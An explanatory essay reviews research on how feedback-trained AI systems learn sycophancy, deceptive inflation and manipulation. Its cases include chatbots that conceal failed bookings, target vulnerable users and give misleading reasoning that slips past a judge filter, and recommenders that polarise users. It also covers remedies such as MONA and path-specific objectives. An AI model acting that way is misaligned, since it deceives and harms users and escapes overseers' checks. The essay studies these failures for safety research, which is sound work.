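Higher trust can do harm even when people have not been flattered. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They made these mistakes even though the confidence level the assistant showed matched its accuracy.

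Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits*, propose a measure that doesn't use reported trust. They add up the reward that the best decisions would have earned and subtract what the person and the AI earned together. If the best decisions in a series would have earned 10 points and the team earned 7, the 3-point difference is their measure of poorly calibrated trust. Flattery cannot improve this figure unless it leads to better decisions. However, the measure can be calculated only once the right decisions are known, and it also counts cases where both the person and the AI were wrong, which no change in trust would have fixed.

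### Raters who see only part of what happened

People can also reward the wrong behaviour without any bias, simply because they can't see everything. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses raters who judge an agent from incomplete observations. For any behaviour,

rater's estimate = true value + overestimate − underestimate

Suppose a robot has an hour to clean a bedroom, and its owner judges the result from a photograph of the open floor:

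| What the robot does | True value | Owner's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans everywhere, including under the bed | 10 | 7 |
| Pushes dirt under the bed and polishes the open floor | 3 | 9 |
| Cleans less, but takes extra photographs to show its work | 8 | 8 |

A reward model that predicted the owner's estimates perfectly would teach the robot to hide the dirt. The paper calls this *deceptive inflation*, in which the agent raises its estimated reward while the rater's overestimates grow. If the robot could not hide dirt, it would learn to take extra photographs, because the owner would rate that 8 and thorough cleaning 7, even though thorough cleaning is worth more. This is *overjustification*, in which the agent corrects an underestimate but the effort outweighs the benefit. Showing one's work is not a fault in itself, and counts as overjustification only if it lowers the true value.

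Training may find the policy that raters estimate to be best even though it is not truly the best. The paper proves that such a policy must show at least one of these two faults compared with a truly best policy that the raters would have ranked lower. This follows from the formula because the chosen policy has a lower true value but a higher estimate, so either the overestimate has grown or the underestimate has shrunk. Neither fault requires an intention to deceive. A similar case is the robot in the card game Cheat, which learned to give false advice that its teammate would never discover.

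### Better-informed judgements

One remedy is to use experts or give raters help, as Sharma and colleagues recommend. One of their tests suggests how much sycophancy better judgement could remove. They sampled 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions from a policy instructed to be sycophantic, then selected the best one. When Claude 2's reward model made the selection, about 75 per cent of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with about 25 per cent when the selection was made by an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

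Expertise may help evaluators less than access to the facts. Wen and colleagues' evaluators were experienced but had only a few minutes, whereas the people who established the right answers to the story questions had no time limit. Annotators for Skywork's reward models had to search the web and run code, which addresses the same problem but costs more per label.

Language models can check more answers than people can, but they do not necessarily avoid the bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values likely to favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had AI judges write grading criteria based on them. They trained one small language model on criteria that emphasised these values and another on criteria that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the first model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the second.

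Another approach is to ask for the judgement later. Suppose a shop's chatbot assures a customer that a laptop will run a certain program. The customer gives the answer five stars, then discovers at home that the program doesn't work. The customer would rate the answer much lower then, but waiting for real consequences can take weeks. *RLHS* (2025) instead simulates what would happen next and shows this to the rater before they judge. In three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people, this made the advice significantly more useful than training on immediate feedback did, while satisfaction remained high.

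The method relies less on the rater and more on the simulation. If the simulation wrongly predicts that the program will run, the rater will approve the bad advice. The paper also acknowledges that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages. A conflict between friends is probably such a case, and someone who sees only their own side of the outcome might still approve of flattery.

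A third remedy is to reward an agent for stating its confidence accurately. Suppose it states a probability c that its answer is right and loses (c − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If it is right 70 per cent of the time, it loses 0.21 on average by stating 70 per cent, 0.25 by stating 50 per cent and 0.30 by claiming certainty. This is a *proper scoring rule* because the agent's expected loss is lowest when it states the probability it believes.

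Other rules can encourage overconfidence. Wen and colleagues paid people evaluating programs $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. At 75 per cent confidence, the payments were $4 and $2. Someone who was 75 per cent sure would earn $7 on average by reporting full confidence and $3.50 by reporting their true confidence. The researchers wanted to discourage answers of "unsure", and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a probability. A chatbot whose raters prefer confident answers faces a similar incentive.

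A proper scoring rule needs someone to establish the right answer, so it suits factual questions better than personal advice. It must also be combined with a reward for being right, since an agent could otherwise score well by making only obviously true statements. As the doctors' mistakes show, people may also follow wrong advice even when the stated confidence is accurate.

### What users know that annotators do not

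Despite these problems, users' approval is still useful because users have information that trained annotators lack. They know what they meant by a question, what they had already tried and whether an explanation made sense to them. An annotator who checks every fact can still choose an answer that is correct but addresses a question the user didn't ask.

People's approval of agreement also contains useful information. In Chatbot Arena, people preferred the more agreeable reply by 14 percentage points when the user's factual claim was valid. Removing every reward for agreement would also penalise chatbots for confirming that a user was right. Shapira and colleagues therefore penalise only agreement with false beliefs.

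How far designers should rely on users' approval depends mainly on whether users can discover a mistake before they rate the answer. Chandna and colleagues doubt that ordinary training on annotators' judgements has been shown to mislead people, but they accept that training on user feedback has misled them in real products. A designer could use approval to judge tone, relevance and clarity, and count it only when a separate check finds no factual error. No such check exists for disputes like those in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, and the person who knows most about what happened is also most likely to reward a chatbot for taking their side.

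## When the agent earns reward by changing the person

When an agent's reward is a person's own judgement, the agent can also raise its reward by changing that person, which changes what counts as success. The site-search robot that gave deliberately wrong advice also changed its partner's trust, but its reward came from the task.

Suppose a recommender shows a viewer one video on each of two evenings, and its reward is the viewer's rating. The ratings depend on the viewer's taste, and a single outrage video is enough to change that taste by the next evening:

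| | Rating of a documentary | Rating of an outrage video |
|---|---|---|
| Original taste | 6 | 4 |
| Changed taste | 2 | 10 |

Two documentaries, which suit the viewer's original taste, earn the agent 6 each, for a total of 12. An outrage video on the first evening earns only 4, but the viewer then rates a second one 10, for a total of 14. With a discount factor γ, the documentaries earn 6 + 6γ and the outrage videos earn 4 + 10γ, so the agent earns more by changing the viewer whenever γ is above one half.

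This is an *influence incentive*. Under the definition in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), an objective creates this incentive if every policy that maximises the objective makes the person's preferences develop differently from how they would have developed if the system did nothing. Making the reward model more accurate doesn't remove the incentive, because even a model that predicted every rating correctly would create it. The recommender doesn't need a concept of taste either, because it can learn by trial and error that outrage on the first evening leads to higher ratings on the second.

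Planning further ahead can strengthen an agent's incentive to change the person. Carroll and colleagues studied people who have two possible sets of preferences and cannot return to the first set after leaving it. They proved that if the average long-run reward is higher after the change, the best policy for an agent that plans far enough ahead is to change the person. In one of their examples, a user values the first conspiracy video at −100 but, once converted, values each later one at 100, so the total reward from converting the user turns positive at the third video.

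### Training on simulated thumbs

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn such strategies from thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users. Another language model played the users and supplied the feedback. The researchers trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad feedback and used the new version in the next round. Their algorithm, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation, learns from individual examples labelled good or bad rather than from pairs.

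The conversations lasted one or two exchanges. They covered four settings with *gameable feedback*, meaning feedback that harmful or deceptive behaviour can make positive:

| Setting | What users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish and leave out the dangers |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or discourage the trip |
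| Advice on a risky action | A good short-term experience after taking the risk | To leave out the risks so that more users went ahead |
| Political questions | Agreement with their views | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, almost all of the chatbot's replies were harmless, except for some of its advice on risky actions. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

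At first, every simulated user gave gameable feedback, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with two groups of users. Background texts suggested that most users were independent and that a minority were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Only the minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them while advising everyone else appropriately. The result held when the texts didn't describe the minority as gullible.

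Training can reward harmful encouragement even if only 2% of users are vulnerable to it, provided the chatbot can tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose such encouragement gains 1 point with a vulnerable user and loses 1 point with anyone else. A chatbot that encouraged everyone would lose 0.96 points per user on average, so training would discourage it. A chatbot that encouraged only the vulnerable users would gain 0.02 points per user on average. Using paid annotators reduces this risk because the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply, but it can still exploit weaknesses that most annotators share.

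Targeting also makes the problem hard to detect. After training in which 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests probably contain few of the cues that trigger the harmful behaviour.

### Safety data and a judge model

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed public safety data into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75 per cent of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on the public tests, so developers could have concluded that the remedy had worked.

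The second remedy was to have another language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a list of principles and a harm score from 1 to 5 with a cut-off at 2. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as bad examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was consistently best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead. For example, it might ask whether someone really wanted to go to New York in that weather. The judge often missed behaviour this subtle. It was better at spotting harmful replies in the therapy and political settings, but the chatbot still learned from borderline replies that passed the filter.

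The researchers also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. It usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, even though it had not been trained on written reasoning. Someone who monitored only this reasoning might be reassured. The reasoning may not reflect what produced the reply, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

### Real users

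The users in the experiment were language models set up to reward harmful replies. The experiment shows that an agent learns to give such replies when they earn reward, but it can't show how often real people would reward them.

Williams and colleagues reply that repeating the training with real users would be very costly and could be unethical. They add that their conclusion holds if even a small minority of users give such feedback. They also cite Wen and colleagues' study, in which people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it was trained. Chandna and colleagues found serious flaws in that study, which weakens this support. The argument about a small minority is stronger, although it depends on the chatbot recognising vulnerable people. The background texts may have made this easier than it would be in ordinary conversation.

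In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for ones that could distort the user's beliefs, replace their value judgements with the chatbot's, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable.

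In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline, so real people do give some of the feedback the simulation assumed. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies also sometimes preferred the riskier reply. Neither result shows that training on feedback caused the risky replies, and people may sometimes want to defer to a chatbot.

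The share of risky conversations in the feedback data appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when Claude wrote the message could not have reflected that later regret.

### Whose preferences should count

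A designer could try to avoid influence incentives by choosing which judgements to reward, but each choice may have its own problem. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore this and order fast food. Refusing overrides what she wants now, while agreeing defeats the purpose of her first request. An assistant rewarded for her future satisfaction may learn to soothe her health worries until she is happy with fast food.

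To analyse such cases, the researchers extend the Markov decision process so that the person's reward function can change too. Each action can affect both the outside world and the person's "cognitive state", which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. They compare eight objectives. The table applies these to the two evenings of videos, assuming that the viewer would have chosen documentaries without the recommender:

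| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Recommender's choice | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Outrage | Rewards profitable changes |
| Final | The person at the end | Outrage | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person at the start | Documentaries | Can block welcome changes |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Documentaries | Can't reward improvements on that path |
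| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence allowed | Documentaries | Rules out most ways of helping |
| Myopic | The person now, one step at a time | Documentaries | Ignores long-term effects |
| Privileged | A version chosen by the designer | Depends on the version | Someone must decide which version is right |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become | Documentaries | May allow only inaction |

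Several common training methods resemble the first three objectives. Recommenders that maximise clicks over time use real-time judgements, and rewards based on surveys have the same weakness if the changed viewer answers the later surveys. Chatbot raters judge a reply after reading it, which is closer to the final objective. Under that objective, outrage scores higher than a documentary even on a single evening, because the changed viewer would give outrage 10 and an unchanged viewer would give the documentary 6.

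Training a chatbot over long conversations with a reward model fitted beforehand resembles the initial objective. This seems safe unless the designer fits the model to someone whose preferences have already changed. A recommender fitted to a viewer who had already acquired a taste for outrage videos would keep showing them even if the viewer later tired of them. Refitting the model might not help, because if the videos sustained that taste, the viewer would go on expressing it.

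The initial objective can also push people away from the preferences they started with. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate it once he became one. An assistant that maximised his initial judgement would push him into poetry and keep him there.

Unambiguous benefit, the most cautious objective, requires every version of the person to judge the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. The original viewer would have watched 12 points' worth of documentaries anyway, so only documentaries pass the test and the recommender adds nothing. The result depends on what the viewer would have watched without the recommender. If the alternative were no videos, worth 0 under either taste, two outrage videos would pass too, since they are worth 8 under the original taste and 20 under the changed one.

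Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful in many situations. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the designer knows every preference a person could have. They argue that this strengthens the conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect information. However, their model can't directly represent people's wishes about their own preferences, such as not wanting to become someone who enjoys outrage, and these wishes might settle some of the cases it leaves open.

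### Recommenders that learned to polarise

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that chose 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. They assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made people more likely to click on articles from their own side, an effect that some studies of social media have found. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one.

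The recommender learned a strategy with three phases. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their views, then mostly showed right-wing articles for the next quarter and left-wing ones for the second half. For right-wing users, it swapped the two kinds of article. It simply showed centrists what they liked, and the simulation did not allow it to polarise them.

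Always showing left-wing articles to the strongly left-wing user would earn 12 clicks on average. Suppose that showing seven right-wing articles first raised the chance that the user clicks a left-wing article to 75 per cent, the highest value in the simulation. The recommender would then earn an average of 0.7 clicks from those seven articles and 17.25 from the 23 left-wing articles that followed, about 18 in total.

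Yet a much simpler rule earned about as much as the learned strategy. It recommended at random for the first third of the session, then stayed with the source that had done best. An agent could therefore earn a high reward without deliberately polarising users, although the random phase may have polarised some by chance. Still, every repeat of the training produced the polarising strategy. This is good evidence that a learning algorithm can find such a strategy, but the researchers assumed the size of its effect on users.

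People can also quit a system that manipulates them. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), a simulated recommender trained to polarise users first built up their trust and engagement, then showed them extreme content. Nearly half of the politically centrist users quit. Losing users discourages this strategy only if the lost reward exceeds the reward from the users who stay.

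### Estimating and penalising the change

Ideally, a platform would know before releasing a recommender how it will change people. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) estimate this from records of what users saw and chose. A neural network infers a user's current taste from their history, and an assumed formula converts that taste into the chance of choosing each available item. By predicting one choice after another, the model can simulate how tastes would develop under a new recommender.

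The researchers then train the recommender on a combined reward for each item:

value to current taste + value to initial taste + value to natural taste

The natural taste is the taste the viewer would have developed with random recommendations. In the two-evening example, if the natural taste matches the original taste, two documentaries earn 36 points and two outrage videos earn 30, so the recommender no longer gains by changing the viewer's taste.

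The researchers tested the method on simulated users. Some tastes were easier to satisfy than others, so the recommender had a reason to change them:

| Recommender | Value to current taste | Value to initial taste | Value to natural taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, ordinary reward | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step at a time, ordinary reward | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead, combined reward | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

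When the recommender planned ahead, the combined reward made its recommendations 30 per cent less valuable when judged by users' current tastes, but much more valuable when judged by their initial and natural tastes. The sum of the three values rose from 6.33 to 16.05, which is unsurprising because the recommender was trained on that sum.

These figures also come from training with direct access to the simulated users. In a more realistic test, the recommender trained on the estimated model of users, and its effect was then measured on the simulated users. The sum was 15.52 with the combined reward and 3.36 with the ordinary one, so the method still worked when its model of users was imperfect.

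### Removing the incentive

A penalty still leaves some reward for changing people, and a large enough gain can outweigh it. Other approaches try to remove the incentive itself:

| Approach | What it prevents | What it costs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | Changing someone now for a later reward | Planning for long-term benefits | Changing someone doesn't pay immediately |
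| Penalty for change | Large departures from tastes considered safe | Engagement and some welcome changes | The designer can predict changes and judge which are safe |
| Path-specific objective | Changing someone as a means to reward | Any reward that depends on the change | Accidental changes do little harm |
| Approval in advance | Multi-step plans that an overseer would not endorse | Good plans that the overseer can't foresee | The overseer can judge an action's future value |

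A *short horizon* solves the two-evening example, because with γ at 0 the recommender considers only the next rating and shows documentaries. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a short horizon can encourage clickbait, which attracts people at first but makes them trust the recommendations less later. A longer horizon takes that loss of trust into account, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. Short horizons are also a poor safeguard for chatbots, since a single reply can change how someone judges it. The therapy chatbot learned harmful behaviour from conversations with only one exchange.

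A *path-specific objective* excludes any reward that the agent gains by changing a chosen part of the world. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call such a part "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for. Political beliefs are an example. The agent trains on the reward it would have earned if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action. In the example, the recommender would count the second outrage video as 4, although the viewer would rate it 10. The two outrage videos would then total 8, which is less than the 12 from documentaries.

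Unlike the initial objective, this method can respond to changes that the agent did not plan. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short route is worth 10 points and the long one 1, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river. The path-specific agent takes the long route, but will use the short one if the person has already fallen in. A recommender of this kind could likewise cater to a taste for outrage that a viewer had picked up from friends.

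Removing the incentive doesn't guarantee that the person stays the same. In a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article, users became more interested in whatever they saw. The path-specific objective slowed but did not stop this change, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some change. Designers also have to estimate what would have happened under the default action. Experiments generally can't determine this over several steps without further assumptions.

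*Approval in advance* still allows an agent to follow long-term plans, but an overseer has to supply the foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train the agent one step at a time on

immediate reward + overseer's estimate of the action's future value

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's consequences. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers also found that this kind of cheating could return when approval depended on outcomes.

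The method depends on the overseer's values as well as their foresight. An overseer who judged the first outrage video by the ratings it would lead to would value it at 4 + 10 = 14, compared with 6 + 6 = 12 for a documentary, and would approve the change in taste. The agent can also still gain by misleading the overseer about its current action, so MONA doesn't prevent sycophancy, as its developers acknowledge. It offers little protection when the overseer is the user the chatbot is trying to please. The developers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time because they judged the risks from those systems too limited to justify the possible loss in performance.

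### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Some systems are meant to influence people, such as a self-driving car that gets another driver to make room. In Sagheb and colleagues' example, the car's reward depends on its progress and its distance from other vehicles, so changing the driver's opinion doesn't change what counts as a good merge. With tutors and therapy chatbots, it is harder to tell which influence is intended, because changing what people believe or want can be the service they provide.

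An influence incentive therefore does not by itself show that a change is wrong. The ratings in the two-evening example could equally come from someone who enjoys a first piano lesson less than a documentary but comes to love playing. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that the influence in their own examples can seem desirable if the story is different.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation by the method of influence. Rational persuasion gives people facts and reasons that they can weigh for themselves, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Under this definition, an attempt to manipulate someone is harmful even if it fails. The European Union's AI Act, however, prohibits subliminal techniques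 and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) considers four factors, namely incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Two of these are especially disputed:

- *Intent.* *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a definition under which a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the intentions of the designers, the product or the user, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in the law of negligence.
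- *Covertness.* The most influential view treats manipulation as hidden influence. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* objects that a guilt trip can manipulate someone without being hidden.

These definitions lead to different conclusions about the chatbot that asked whether a user really wanted to go to New York in that weather. It would pass a test based on the designers' intentions, because nobody designed it to discourage trips, but it might fail one based on foreseeable harm, at least if the company knew of the experiment. The question is manipulative by Akbulut and colleagues' definition, because it distracts the user from a failed booking that the chatbot has concealed. The harm is probably too small to count under the AI Act.

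Measuring manipulation is also difficult. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. Some people talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed either to use manipulative techniques or simply to pursue a hidden goal, while others read information cards. The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict its success. A filter that counts such techniques could therefore miss the most effective influence, but a penalty for every changed mind would also punish the model for persuading people with good evidence.

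*Who's in Charge?* proposes testing whether an interaction leaves people with less accurate beliefs, or leads them to judgements and actions that do not reflect their own values. Under this test, asking an AI for advice and following it is not harmful in itself. Applying the test requires knowing which values are the person's own, and a chatbot may already have influenced those values. In Alice's case, someone would have to decide whether her wish to eat well or her later wish for fast food should count.
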